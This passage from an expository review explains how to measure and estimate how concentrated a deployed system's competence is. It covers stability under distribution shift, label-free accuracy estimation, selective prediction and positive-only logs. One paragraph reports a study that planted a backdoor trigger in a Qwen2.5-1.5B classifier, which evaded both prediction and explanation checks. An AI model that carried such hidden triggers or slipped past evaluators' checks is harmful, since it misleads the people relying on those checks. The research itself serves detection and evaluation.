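$$W_\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{f}{\alpha}\right)$$

so nothing about the system matters except its average. Stability behaves in the same way. With only two possible outcomes, the smallest shift that raises failure from $f$ to $\ell$ is

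$$\ell \ln\frac{\ell}{f} + (1-\ell)\ln\frac{1-\ell}{1-f}$$

which comes to about 0.071 nats here. Now compare the support assistant with one that fails on 11.4% of requests of every type. No change in the mix of types could do the second assistant any harm, but the individual results don't show the difference:

| Measure | Support assistant | Assistant failing 11.4% on every type |
|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth, by type | 69% | 11.4% |
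| Worst tenth, individual results | 100% | 100% |
| $\alpha^*$ for a 25% limit, by type | 0.395 | 0 |
| $\alpha^*$ for a 25% limit, individual results | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Stability, by type | 0.153 nats | infinite |
| Stability, individual results | 0.071 nats | 0.071 nats |

When the calculation uses individual results, the imagined shift can be toward exactly the requests that failed, including the 2% of billing questions the assistant got wrong. Such a precise shift is possible if those failures have something in common, such as an unusual phrase that becomes popular, but that risk is different from a change in what customers ask about.

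Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate the same contrast with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that produce almost the same regression line. For the first set, the s-value of the slope is 0.465 if anything about the data may shift, but 0 if only the mix of values on the horizontal axis may change. The slope could fall to zero if the relationship between the variables changed, but not if someone only sampled a different range.

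Calculating stability by type assumes that the mix of requests within each type stays the same, so the result depends on how the evaluator defines the types, as the indices of breadth do. If the company merged technical faults with unsupported languages, stability would rise slightly, from 0.153 to 0.166 nats. If it instead merged billing with unsupported languages, and passwords with technical faults, the worst remaining type would be refunds, with a failure rate of 20%. No mix of the three remaining types could reach a failure rate of 25%, so stability would be infinite.

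If a system's answers vary between runs, an evaluator can also avoid the problem by running each request several times, as in the consistency tests described earlier, and using that request's own failure rate. Zhai and colleagues imagine five models that are each 90% accurate, with at least four of them right on every input. If a program picks one of the five at random each time, the chance of failure on the worst tenth of inputs is 20%, compared with 100% for any single model. With only a few runs per request, though, chance would make the failure rates look more spread out than they are, and the assistant would seem less stable than it is.

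### Do the more stable systems hold up better?

Namkoong and colleagues tested stability on two problems. In the first, a simulated server had to choose which of three kinds of job to do next, and the cost of each job rose with the square of the time it spent in the system. They compared a neural network trained by trial and error, a simple rule that weighs the cost of delay against the speed of service, and first come, first served. Each policy ran 100,000 times:

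| Policy | Average cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| Simple rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| First come, first served | 2,337 | 0.108 |

They set the limit at about twice the neural network's average cost. The simple rule cost slightly more than the network on average but was slightly more stable, and this advantage grew as they raised the limit. They then simulated five specific shifts, such as a sudden rise in arrivals or a gradual slowdown in service, and the simple rule held up better than the network. The calculation could use individual runs here because costs vary continuously and so contain more information than a record of successes and failures.

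The second problem used real data from the National Health Interview Survey, an American survey. The researchers put themselves in the position of an analyst in 2015 who wants to predict whether a low-income person has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. The models used 396 variables, but the researchers allowed only a few central ones to shift, including education, working hours and home visits by health workers. As with the types of support request, they needed a failure rate for people with given characteristics, which they estimated with a separate model. The limit was an error rate of 44%, about three times the actual one:

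| Model | Error in 2015 data | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |

LightGBM had the lowest error but was the least stable. On survey data from later years, up to 2018, its accuracy fell substantially, while that of the other two models stayed steady. The researchers found that it had relied too heavily on the number of home visits, which changed a lot over the period.

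The size of the differences in stability was much less informative. LightGBM's stability was only 0.07 lower than the random forest's, yet LightGBM did far worse in later years. Logistic regression's stability was 0.26 higher than the random forest's, but the two performed about equally well in those years. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too cautious for such fine comparisons. A company could use it to decide which systems need a closer look, but these results give little reason to prefer a system that scores 0.97 to one that scores 0.71.

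None of these experiments involved a language model, but the calculation requires only failure rates by task type, which many benchmarks publish. In the τ²-bench results from *XYEval*, Gemini 3.1 Pro fails on 16.0% of airline tasks and 2.6% of telecom tasks, while GPT-5.5 fails on 10.0% and 12.3%. If a business had equal numbers of each task, Gemini would fail less often, at 9.3% against 11.2%. Suppose the business could tolerate a failure rate of 14%. Gemini would reach that limit if airline tasks grew from half to 85% of the total, a shift of 0.27 nats, but no mix of these tasks would take GPT-5.5 past it. If the limit were 17%, neither model could reach it under any mix, and the business could choose the one with the lower average failure rate.

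### Severe limits and missing inputs

The more failure an evaluator tolerates, the harder stability is to estimate. Namkoong and colleagues prove this for costs with no upper bound, such as those that depend on waiting times. For moderate limits on acceptable cost, the error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data. Above a threshold that depends on how quickly high costs become rare, the error shrinks more slowly. At a limit of twice that threshold, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. They also prove that no other method could do substantially better across the kinds of distribution they consider.

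Failure rates can't exceed 100%, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the support assistant, but a similar problem arises as the limit rises. Unsupported languages make up an eighth of the tilted mix at a limit of 25%, and about 36% at a limit of 50%, where stability is 0.90 nats. A sample of 1,000 current requests would include only about 30 in unsupported languages, so at the 50% limit those 30 would carry more than a third of the weight in the calculation. Small values of $\alpha$ cause the same problem for the worst-share method.

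Neither measure accounts for inputs that never occur in current traffic. KL divergence is infinite for any mix that includes them, and an input type with no requests can't be part of the worst share.

### The competence envelope

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) proves that two models can be identical by every measure that uses only the test inputs, the correct answers and the models' outputs, and still perform very differently on later data. The proof adds a feature that is always zero in the test data. One model doesn't use the feature and the other gives it a large weight, so they behave identically until the feature becomes nonzero, when the second model starts to fail. In a small simulation, the two models' predictions matched exactly on the test data, but their later accuracies were 82% and 41%.

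This theorem covers both worst-case subpopulation performance and stability. Two support assistants could have the same $\alpha^*$ and the same stability today even if one of them would break down as soon as the company introduced a new format for order numbers. The theorem shows that such pairs exist but not that they are common, and Shakhovska and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A second theorem extends the result to features that vary slightly in the test data, in which case the measured differences between the models are small but not zero.

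One paper concludes that evaluators should also check how a model reaches its answers. It defines a competence envelope as the set of operating conditions under which a model passes two checks. For the prediction check, the model gives a set of possible answers intended to include the right one 90% of the time, and the set has to include it at least 88% of the time. For the explanation check, the influence of each input feature has to stay close to a reference profile. The paper proves that such an envelope exists and that its edge lies where either check first fails, but the proof assumes that the model passes both checks under normal conditions and that the results only get worse as conditions do.

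The researchers have only test results on how the region shrinks when several problems occur at once. They had conjectured that problems such as scarce training data and mislabeled examples would together increase error by more than the sum of their separate effects. In data from Telegram, Reddit and a breast cancer study, the combined effect was close to the sum, and they report that the strongest form of their conjecture failed.

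The region did shrink, because different problems affected different checks. When the model predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages people would forward widely, the prediction check fell from 93% to 82% between January and May as the news changed. The distance from the reference profile rose from 0.13 to 0.33 when the number of training examples fell from 4,000 to 300. A region that requires passing both checks will always shrink when either fails, so it is more useful to know that an evaluator who ran only one check would have missed one of the problems.

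It is less clear that the explanation check catches the hidden weaknesses that motivate it. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare cue in the Telegram training data. Adding that cue to a message later made the model misread the message in up to 88% of cases, but the prediction check stayed at about 90%. The explanation profile drifted as the attack grew stronger, but only to 0.18, still within the paper's passing limit of 0.20.

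They repeated the attack on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they had adapted to the same task. When they altered a fifth of the training examples in one class, the attack worked 99% of the time, compared with 39% when they altered none, and the prediction check stayed between 88% and 90%. The explanation check, which examines how the model reached its answers, also failed to detect the attack, because both checks used the same clean messages and none of these contained the planted phrase. The researchers ran each level of the attack only once and call the result a boundary case.

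## Can performance on new inputs be estimated without checking the answers?

The worst-case measures in the last section cover every shift up to a certain size. A company that has already received new requests can ask a narrower question about how often its assistant is succeeding on them. Staff can find out directly by checking a sample of the answers and labeling each one right or wrong. But checking costs money, and sometimes the correct label isn't known until later. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan, which may default only months after the lender approved it.

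Researchers have looked for ways to estimate performance from a labeled sample of old requests and an unlabeled sample of new ones. The old sample has to include both successes and failures, so a log that marks only successes is not enough.

### Reweighting known success rates

Importance weighting counts each old request more or less heavily depending on how much more or less common its type has become. Suppose the support assistant's five request types became equally common. Billing would fall from 50% of requests to 20%, so each labeled billing request would count 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. Unsupported languages would rise from 3% to 20%, so each of those requests would count 6.7 times. If $P'_i$ is the new share of type $i$, the estimate is

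$$\sum_i P_i \cdot \frac{P'_i}{P_i} \cdot c_i = \sum_i P'_i\, c_i = 64.6\%$$

This is exactly the equal-weight average from the first section, and nobody has checked a single new answer.

In practice the company would know its success rates only from a sample. With 1,000 labeled requests, the 30 or so in unsupported languages would carry a fifth of the weight, and the standard error of the reweighted estimate would be about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the current mix. If customers started sending photographs, which the old sample doesn't contain, reweighting couldn't account for them.

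Reweighting fails after the concept shift from the first section, in which a shorter refund window cut success on refunds from 80% to 50%. The requests stay the same, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 88.6%, but the true rate falls to 85.6%. If the request types were equally common, the estimate would be 64.6% and the true rate 58.6%.

The assistant's answers and its confidence in them also stay the same. Any method that uses only the old labels, the new requests and the assistant's outputs must therefore give the same estimate whether or not the policy changed.

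### Why no method works for every shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. They assume that an evaluator has complete knowledge of the old data, including the right answers, and of the new inputs. The evaluator can still work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some further assumption determines how likely each answer is to be right for each new input. If two different sets of these probabilities remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. The evaluator sees the same data in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one of them.

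Garg and colleagues show that even an evaluator who knows the shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift, but not which, can get the wrong answer. Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but the same problem can arise with refunds. Suppose the assistant approves every refund request that mentions a defect and declines the rest. At present, 92% of requests mention a defect. Of these, 82.6% deserve approval, as do half of the others, so the assistant is right 80% of the time. Next month, only 86% of requests mention a defect.

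| | Now | Next month, if customers only word requests differently | Next month, if fewer customers deserve a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that mention a defect | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| Requests that deserve approval | 80% | 78% | 40% |
| Success on refunds | 80% | 78% | 50% |

The middle column shows a covariate shift, in which a request that mentions a defect is as likely to deserve approval as before. The last column shows the label shift from the first section, in which only the proportion of deserving customers changes. The company sees the same requests in both cases, so to choose between 78% and 50%, it has to know something about why the requests changed, such as whether it has just redesigned the refund form.

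Each method below therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, and an evaluator who uses a method should be able to say why its assumption is likely to hold.

### Using the system's own confidence

Many classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the classifier's confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new inputs. This estimate works if the classifier is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, but a classifier that meets this standard on old data may be badly overconfident on new data.

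Garg and colleagues instead use confidence to set a threshold. Suppose the support company has 1,000 labeled requests, of which the assistant got 114 wrong. The company sets a confidence threshold so that exactly 114 of these requests fall below it, then counts how many new requests fall below the same threshold. If 290 out of 1,000 do, the company estimates a failure rate of 29%. Only the totals have to match, so the requests below the threshold don't have to be the ones the assistant got wrong. The company assumes the totals will also match on the new requests.

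The researchers compared this method with several others, mostly on image classifiers. The figures below are average errors in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | Average confidence | Disagreement between two models | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
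| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, same kinds as in training | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the rows marked "new kinds", the categories stayed the same but the pictures showed varieties the classifier had not seen in training. The threshold had the smallest error in every row, but on new kinds it was still off by 11 and 18 points. An evaluator worried about narrow competence cares mostly about inputs like these, so the small errors on familiar kinds are not very reassuring.

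### Comparing several models

An evaluator can give two models the same new requests and count how often their answers agree, without knowing the right answers. Both models may make the same mistake, so their agreement rate can differ from their accuracy. But *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a regular relationship between agreement and accuracy.

They took hundreds of neural networks and plotted each network's accuracy on new images against its accuracy on old ones. On many data sets the points fell close to a straight line, once the researchers had applied a transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$ (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve), that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. They then plotted how often each pair of networks agreed on the new images against how often the pair agreed on the old ones. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did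 too, and the two lines were almost the same:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) + b$$

An evaluator can therefore find $a$ and $b$ from agreement, which can be measured without labels, and use them to convert a known accuracy on old inputs into an estimate for new ones. For images with artificial fog, the agreement line had $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. For a network that was right on 88.6% of clear images, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 79.1% in fog, while the line through the actual accuracies gives 78.2%.

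If the agreement points don't lie near a line, the evaluator knows not to trust the method's estimate. On eight data sets where the points did lie near a line, an improved version of the method had an average error of about 2 percentage points or less on seven and 3.9 on the other. The points were widely scattered for images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, and the errors were about 5 percentage points. No other method in the comparison did well on those two data sets either.

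The warning sign wouldn't help with the refund policy. If the company ran twenty assistants on its refund requests, each would give the same answers after the policy change as before. Every pair would agree exactly as often, so the points would form a perfect line, and the estimate would still be just as wrong. The match between the two lines has also only been observed in neural networks, not proved. Baek and colleagues found that the lines don't match for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

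A company with only one model may still be able to use the method, since copies saved at different stages of a single training run gave errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two image data sets.

### Assuming the mix of right answers stays the same

Average confidence doesn't account for how common each correct answer was in the past, a weakness that Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) set out to correct in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*. Suppose the assistant approves ten new refund requests, each with 95% confidence. Average confidence suggests a 5% failure rate. But only 80% of past requests deserved approval, so if that rate hasn't changed, two of the ten approvals are probably mistakes.

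Optimal transport is a way of calculating the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here it matches each of the assistant's answers to a right answer drawn from the old mix, at a cost equal to the probability that the assistant gave to anything else. Eight answers match "approve" at a cost of 0.05 each, and two have to match "decline" at a cost of 0.95:

$$\frac{8 \times 0.05 + 2 \times 0.95}{10} = 23\%$$

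If two of the ten customers should have been refused, the true failure rate is 20%, and the new estimate is much closer than the 5% from average confidence. If all ten deserved their refunds, the true rate is zero and average confidence is closer. Lu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the failure rate is never lower than the one from average confidence, which makes it more cautious. In tests on eleven data sets, a version that also uses a threshold had errors up to three times smaller than those of earlier methods.

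The assumption that the mix of right answers stays the same suits some problems better than others. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the method to radar, assuming that the background reflections change while the proportions of real targets stay about the same. They also point out that two detectors with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, which comparing them can't reveal. For a support company, the main risk is a change in what customers ask for, which may well change the mix of right answers too.

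### Newer estimators

Recent work mostly refines these ideas. A single confidence threshold can give the right total on old data while overstating success on common classes and understating it on rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that can set a separate threshold for each class the model predicts. The researchers tested it on three image classification tasks under 197 shifts. Most of the shifts were artificial corruptions, but seven were collections of skin-lesion images from other institutions. For the two image sets with artificial corruptions, the researchers gave the training data 100 times as many examples of the most common class as of the rarest.

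Separate thresholds reduced the average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points for Garg and colleagues' method, and from 4.5 to 2.9 points for a version that first adjusts the model's confidence. The improvement was larger for the F1 score, where the average error fell from 21 to 14 points. The F1 score combines the share of the cases a model flags that are real with the share of real cases that it flags.

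In a further test, closer to the problem of concentrated competence, the new images came only from the two rarest classes. The estimate's average error was 27.0 points with shared settings and still 21.7 with separate ones. The estimate was therefore least reliable when inputs shifted to the classes the model had seen least, which it is also most likely to get wrong.

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, improve on importance weighting for data in tables, such as credit records. With many variables, it is hard to estimate how much more common each combination has become. They instead choose some statistics of the new data and find the smallest change to the old data, measured by KL divergence, that reproduces them. The weight on old example $i$ is

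$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{\,\xi \cdot \Phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,\xi \cdot \Phi(x_j)}}$$

where $\Phi(x_i)$ lists the chosen statistics for that example and $\xi$ sets how strongly each one counts. (This $\Phi$ has nothing to do with the normal curve in the formula for agreement between models.) It is the same kind of exponential tilt as in the calculation of stability, but the tilt now aims to match what the evaluator has observed and not to reach a limit on failure.

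The choice of statistics matters. If the company matched only average request length, it couldn't tell a month of 50-word messages from one in which half had 10 words and half had 90. Amoukou and colleagues therefore divide each variable and the model's own predictions into ten ranges, and match the share of the data in each range. They report that their estimates of error on new data were 30–70% better than those of the leading earlier methods.

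Their theory also limits how wrong the estimate can be. If the chosen statistics capture every way in which two possible rules could disagree, the estimate's error can't exceed the sum of two error rates, one on the old data and one on the new, for the single rule that does best on both together. In the refund example, 30% of refund requests arrive between day 14 and day 30, and the right answer to each is "approve" under the old policy and "decline" under the new one. Any fixed rule gets these requests wrong under one policy or the other. Refunds are a tenth of traffic, so the sum is at least 3%, even for a rule that gets everything else right. The estimate is off by exactly that much. The company couldn't have calculated the limit in advance, though, because that requires knowing the new right answers.

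### When the records are faulty as well

So far the company's records have described the new requests correctly, but suppose a fault in its logs tags a fifth of all requests, all of them billing questions, as written in an unsupported language. The recorded traffic would look the same as in the launch in a new country, and importance weighting would estimate a success rate of 71.0%. If the assistant never sees the tags, its actual success rate would still be 88.6%.

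Leest and colleagues tested this kind of problem with data from a music streaming service. A model predicted which users would cancel, and the researchers estimated its F1 score after three changes. In one, more users were inactive. In another, a failed link between two tables set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. The third combined the two. The table shows the average error over 30 trials, on a scale where F1 runs from 0 to 1:

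| Change | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gave almost perfect estimates when users had really changed, but it treated the faulty records as inactive users who were likely to cancel. Optimal transport, in a form that assumes each user's outcome stays the same while the recorded data change, had the opposite problem. When users had changed and records were also faulty, assuming that nothing had changed would have given a better estimate than either method.

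The researchers propose monitoring the data pipeline to find faulty records, then reproducing both changes on the old labeled data. In the support example, the company would add the same wrong tags to its old billing requests before comparing them with the new ones. In experiments on real data with simulated faults, handling the two causes separately generally gave better estimates. The method only works for faults that the monitoring can detect, so a company has to build the monitoring before it needs the estimate.

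### Answering only when confident

A company that can't be sure how well its assistant will do on new requests can let it answer only the ones it is confident about and pass the rest to staff. This is selective prediction. The system gives each request a score $s(x)$ and answers if the score is at least some threshold $t$. Its selective error is the failure rate on the requests it answers:

$$R(t) = P(\text{wrong} \mid s(x) \ge t)$$

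Researchers call the share of requests that a system answers its "coverage". The first section defines coverage differently, so the tables here use "share answered" instead. A risk-coverage curve plots selective error against the share answered, and shows how many of the requests a system can answer without exceeding a given error rate.

Suppose the support assistant's confidence depends only on the type of request and ranks the types correctly. As the company lowers the threshold, the assistant takes on one type after another:

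| Types answered | Share answered, current traffic | Error | Share answered, equal shares | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 2.0% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Also passwords | 80% | 3.1% | 40% | 3.5% |
| Also refunds | 90% | 5.0% | 60% | 9.0% |
| Also technical faults | 97% | 9.0% | 80% | 21.8% |
| Also unsupported languages | 100% | 11.4% | 100% | 35.4% |

With a target error of 5%, the assistant could answer 90% of current traffic. If the types were equally common, it could answer only about 44% (billing, passwords and a fifth of refunds). Managers can therefore use the curve to see concentration as the amount of work that would go back to staff if the mix changed.

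The curve depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the assistant's confidence had nothing to do with whether it was right, its error would be 11.4% however few requests it answered. The curve also describes only the data used to compute it. After the refund policy changed, the assistant would still answer the same 90% of requests with the same confidence, but its error on them would rise from 5.0% to 8.3%.

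### How much data a guarantee needs

A curve from a small sample may look good by luck. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) ask how many labeled examples it takes to certify that a system meets a target. The target is usually 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the answers the system gives are correct. They use an exact binomial test, which limits the chance of certifying a system that falls short.

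Suppose a system's true error on the requests it answers is 5%, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of issuing a wrong certificate. The evaluator needs 179 labeled examples of answered requests to give the system an 80% chance of passing. Certifying 50 types of request separately, while keeping the chance of any wrong certificate within 5%, takes 450 examples per type. If the true error is 9%, so that the system only just meets the target, it takes 13,407 per type. For a type that makes up 3% of traffic, the company would have to label about 6,000 requests to get 179 examples. Rare types, where a narrow system is most likely to fail, therefore require the most labeling to certify.

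The share of work a certified system can handle varies widely. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that called software tools, was right 83% of the time. With a single certificate for all its calls, it could handle all of them at an accuracy target of 70%, 79% of them at a target of 80%, but only 17% at a target of 90%. A classifier that moderated online comments could handle 97% at the 90% target, but its initial accuracy of 89% was already close to the target.

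Priye and colleagues also tested what happens to a certified system when the data shift. They used models that work out what a customer wants from a short message, and increased the share of out-of-scope messages, which ask for something the system isn't built to do. In the original evaluation data, 6.25% of messages were out of scope. With 30% out of scope, the results were:

| Response to the shift | Precision | Share answered |
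|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | – |
| Reweight, with the exact change in the mix known | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweight, with the change estimated from unlabeled messages | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Exact reweighting restored the guarantee, but the system then answered fewer than half of the messages. With estimated weights it answered more, but its precision fell short of 90%. In deployment the company would usually have to estimate the weights, so the last row is more realistic.

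The researchers then kept the messages the same but turned some of the models' confident, correct answers into errors, as a change of policy would. Reweighting didn't help because the inputs hadn't changed. When they did this to 5% of eligible cases, new labels brought precision back to 91.3%, but the system answered only 51.7% of messages. At 10%, no system passed certification, so none answered any messages.

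Checking a small share of the traffic didn't catch small changes of this kind quickly. A monitor that labeled 5% of the traffic had a detection rate of only 11.3% for a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes, presumably meaning that it raised the alarm in about one run in nine. Without any labels, it would have had no evidence of the shift.

Larger changes are much easier to detect, particularly if the company checks each type of request separately. Suppose it checks 20 refund answers after announcing its new policy and raises an alarm if 12 or fewer are right. If the success rate is still 80%, the chance of a false alarm is 3%. If the rate has dropped to 50%, the chance of detecting the drop is 87%. A random sample of 20 requests from all its traffic would include only about two refunds and would probably miss the change.

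## What can deployment logs show when failures are not recorded?

The methods in the last section start from a sample of old requests with both successes and failures marked. Many deployed systems instead keep a positive-only log, which marks successes but not failures. For example, a company may save only the answers its customers accepted, or rely on satisfied customers to click "solved". A request without a mark may have failed, or it may have succeeded without the customer clicking.

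Failures also affect which requests arrive later. Suppose the support assistant starts with 1,000 requests a month, and half of the customers it fails never send that type of request again. After three months, requests in unsupported languages would drop from 30 a month to 5 and requests about technical faults from 70 to 24, while billing requests would drop only from 500 to 485. The overall success rate would rise from 88.6% to 93.4%, even though the assistant had not improved at any type of request.

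*Log2NS* (Thimmisetty, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) calls the general problem survivorship bias and illustrates it with the Second World War bombers that came home with bullet holes. The holes showed where a plane could be hit and still land, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised adding armor where the returning planes had no holes. The paper supplements firewall logs with a formal model of the firewall's rules, which can be used to prove whether a kind of traffic could get through even if no log contains it. A support company has no complete set of rules for its assistant, so it has to get the missing information some other way.

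### One log, many possible assistants

The assistant handles 886 of 1,000 requests acceptably. If the log contains only those 886, billing makes up 55.3% of it, passwords 32.2%, refunds 9.0%, technical faults 3.2% and unsupported languages 0.3%, which is three entries. Those three successes came from 30 requests, but the log would be identical if the assistant had received only three requests in unsupported languages and handled all of them acceptably.

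The other types have the same problem. If $P_i$ is a type's share of requests and $c_i$ its success rate, its share of the log is

$$L_i = \frac{P_i\, c_i}{\sum_j P_j\, c_j}$$

Any set of success rates can fit the log, as long as none is zero. Dividing each log share by the chosen rate and rescaling gives a mix of requests that would produce the same log shares. Even a perfect assistant fits, if its requests arrived in the same proportions as the log entries. Statisticians say that competence is not identified, which means that more data of the same kind would make the log shares more precise but still wouldn't reveal the success rates.

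### Adding a record of every request

Most companies can count incoming requests whether or not the answers were any good. Dividing each type's share of the log by its share of requests gives

$$\frac{L_i}{P_i} = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j P_j\, c_j}$$

| Request type | Share of log | Share of requests | Ratio | Success rate if billing never fails | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 55.3% | 50% | 1.11 | 100% | 98% |
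| Passwords | 32.2% | 30% | 1.07 | 96.9% | 95% |
| Refunds | 9.0% | 10% | 0.90 | 81.6% | 80% |
| Technical faults | 3.2% | 7% | 0.45 | 40.8% | 40% |
| Unsupported language | 0.3% | 3% | 0.11 | 10.2% | 10% |

The denominator is the same for every type, so the ratios give relative competence. The assistant is nearly ten times as likely to succeed on billing as on unsupported languages. These ratios are enough to calculate the indices of breadth that ignore the overall level, such as KL divergence and the Gini coefficient, so a company can measure how concentrated its assistant's competence is without knowing how often it succeeds overall.

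To find the absolute level, it needs one more piece of information, or an assumption. If it assumes that billing questions never fail, it can set that rate to 100% and scale the others to match, which gives an overall success rate of 90.4%. The true rate is 88.6%, because billing succeeds 98% of the time. The estimate can't be too low, because no type can succeed more than 100% of the time, so 90.4% is the highest overall rate that fits the ratios. The ratios don't set a lower limit above zero. An assistant with half the success rate on every type would have the same ratios and an overall rate of 44.3%.

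The total number of requests would also give the overall success rate, since 886 successes out of 1,000 requests is 88.6%. But this works only if the log records every success. If customers mark half of them, the log has 443 entries, and the company can't tell this assistant from one that succeeds half as often but has every success marked.

### When customers mark some successes more readily

The ratios are accurate as long as customers mark the same fraction of successes for every type. Let $m_i$ be the chance that a success of type $i$ gets a mark. The shares in the log are then proportional to $P_i\, m_i\, c_i$, so the ratios reflect $m_i c_i$ instead of $c_i$.

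A customer whose broken router works again may be more likely to click "solved" than one who wanted to know the date of an invoice. If customers marked successes on technical faults twice as often as other successes, the assistant would seem to succeed on 82% of technical faults, again assuming that it never fails on billing questions. It would look equally good at technical faults and refunds, when it is really half as good at technical faults.

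Customers may also mark failures as successes, so the log can be wrong as well as incomplete. In the refund example from the first section, 80% of requests deserve approval. The assistant correctly approves 76% of all requests and correctly declines 4%, but it wrongly approves another 16%. The customers who got money they weren't owed have no reason to complain. If everyone with an approved refund clicked "solved" and nobody else did, the log would show success on 92% of refund requests, and the correct refusals would not be counted as successes.

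### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

Machine learning researchers call this problem positive-unlabeled learning. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) addresses it for a database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. The goal was a program to find more proteins to include, but nobody keeps a list of proteins that don't belong. In the support company's case, the positive examples are requests the assistant handled acceptably, and customers have marked some of these.

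Elkan and Noto assume that every positive example has the same chance $m$ of getting a mark, whatever its features. It follows that

$$P(\text{marked} \mid x) = m\, c(x)$$

A model that predicts which requests customers will mark therefore also predicts competence, up to a constant factor. Its predictions rank requests correctly as they are, but the company has to divide them by $m$ to get success rates.

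They recommend estimating $m$, the share of successes that are marked, by averaging the model's predictions over the marked examples. In a test on artificial data where the true value was 0.2, 20 marked examples gave an estimate of 0.193. But their derivation assumes that any example with the same features as a marked one is also positive. That may be reasonable for a protein, but an assistant can answer one billing question correctly and fail on the next. If customers mark half of all successes, a model given only the request type predicts a 49% chance of a mark for a billing question and a 5% chance for a request in an unsupported language. Its average prediction over the marked requests is 46.6%, below the true 50%. Since 44.3% of all requests are marked, the estimated success rate is 44.3/46.6, or 95.0%.

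Elkan and Noto's alternative is to use the model's highest prediction. Here that is 49%, which again gives 90.4%. They prefer the average in practice because the highest prediction depends on a single example and so varies more. But competence is rarely all or nothing, so the highest prediction looks like the better starting point for measuring it, provided there are plenty of requests of each type.

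Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field, explain why some such assumption is unavoidable. Even if the chance of a mark is constant, an unmarked example can mean either that positives are rare or that marks are. They list four assumptions that would settle the overall share of positives, from strongest to weakest:

- **Positive and negative examples never overlap.** Each type of request would then always succeed or always fail. All five types appear in the log, so the company would conclude that its assistant never fails.
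- **Some group defined by particular features is entirely positive.** This is the assumption that billing never fails, and it gives 90.4%.
- **Some rule, however complicated, picks out a group that is entirely positive.** If a certain kind of billing question really did always succeed, the company could use it in place of billing as a whole and get exactly 88.6%.
- **The failures don't contain a hidden copy of the successes.** The assistant breaks this rule slightly. Of its 11.4 failures per 100 requests, 1.8 could be set aside in exactly the same proportions as its successes. A method that relies on this assumption counts them as successes, which again gives 88.6 + 1.8 = 90.4%.

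With the third option, an analyst may be tempted to search many small groups for the one with the highest ratio. That group's ratio may be high only by chance, in which case the estimate of $m$ is too high and the assistant looks worse than it is.

Some decisions don't require the absolute success rate, such as which types of request the assistant should answer. If marking is constant, the log shows the share $r$ of all successes that each choice would keep, but not how often the chosen requests would succeed. Bekker and Davis describe a score that rises with both, $r^2$ divided by the share of requests answered. The score is 0.96 for billing and passwords, 1.03 with refunds added, 1.02 with technical faults as well, and 1.00 for all five types. It is therefore highest when technical faults and unsupported languages go to staff, but it doesn't show whether the assistant's remaining answers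 are good enough.

Constant marking is the assumption most likely to fail in a real log. Bekker and Davis also describe a milder assumption, in which the positives that most resemble negatives are least likely to be marked, as when doctors miss a disease with few symptoms. The types then keep their order, but the weak ones look even weaker. If customers marked half of the successes on billing but a quarter of those on technical faults, the assistant's apparent success rate on technical faults would be 20%. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that current methods for biased marks either need an estimate of each example's chance of being marked or make overly restrictive assumptions, and proposes a more general assumption.

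### Records of where a species lives

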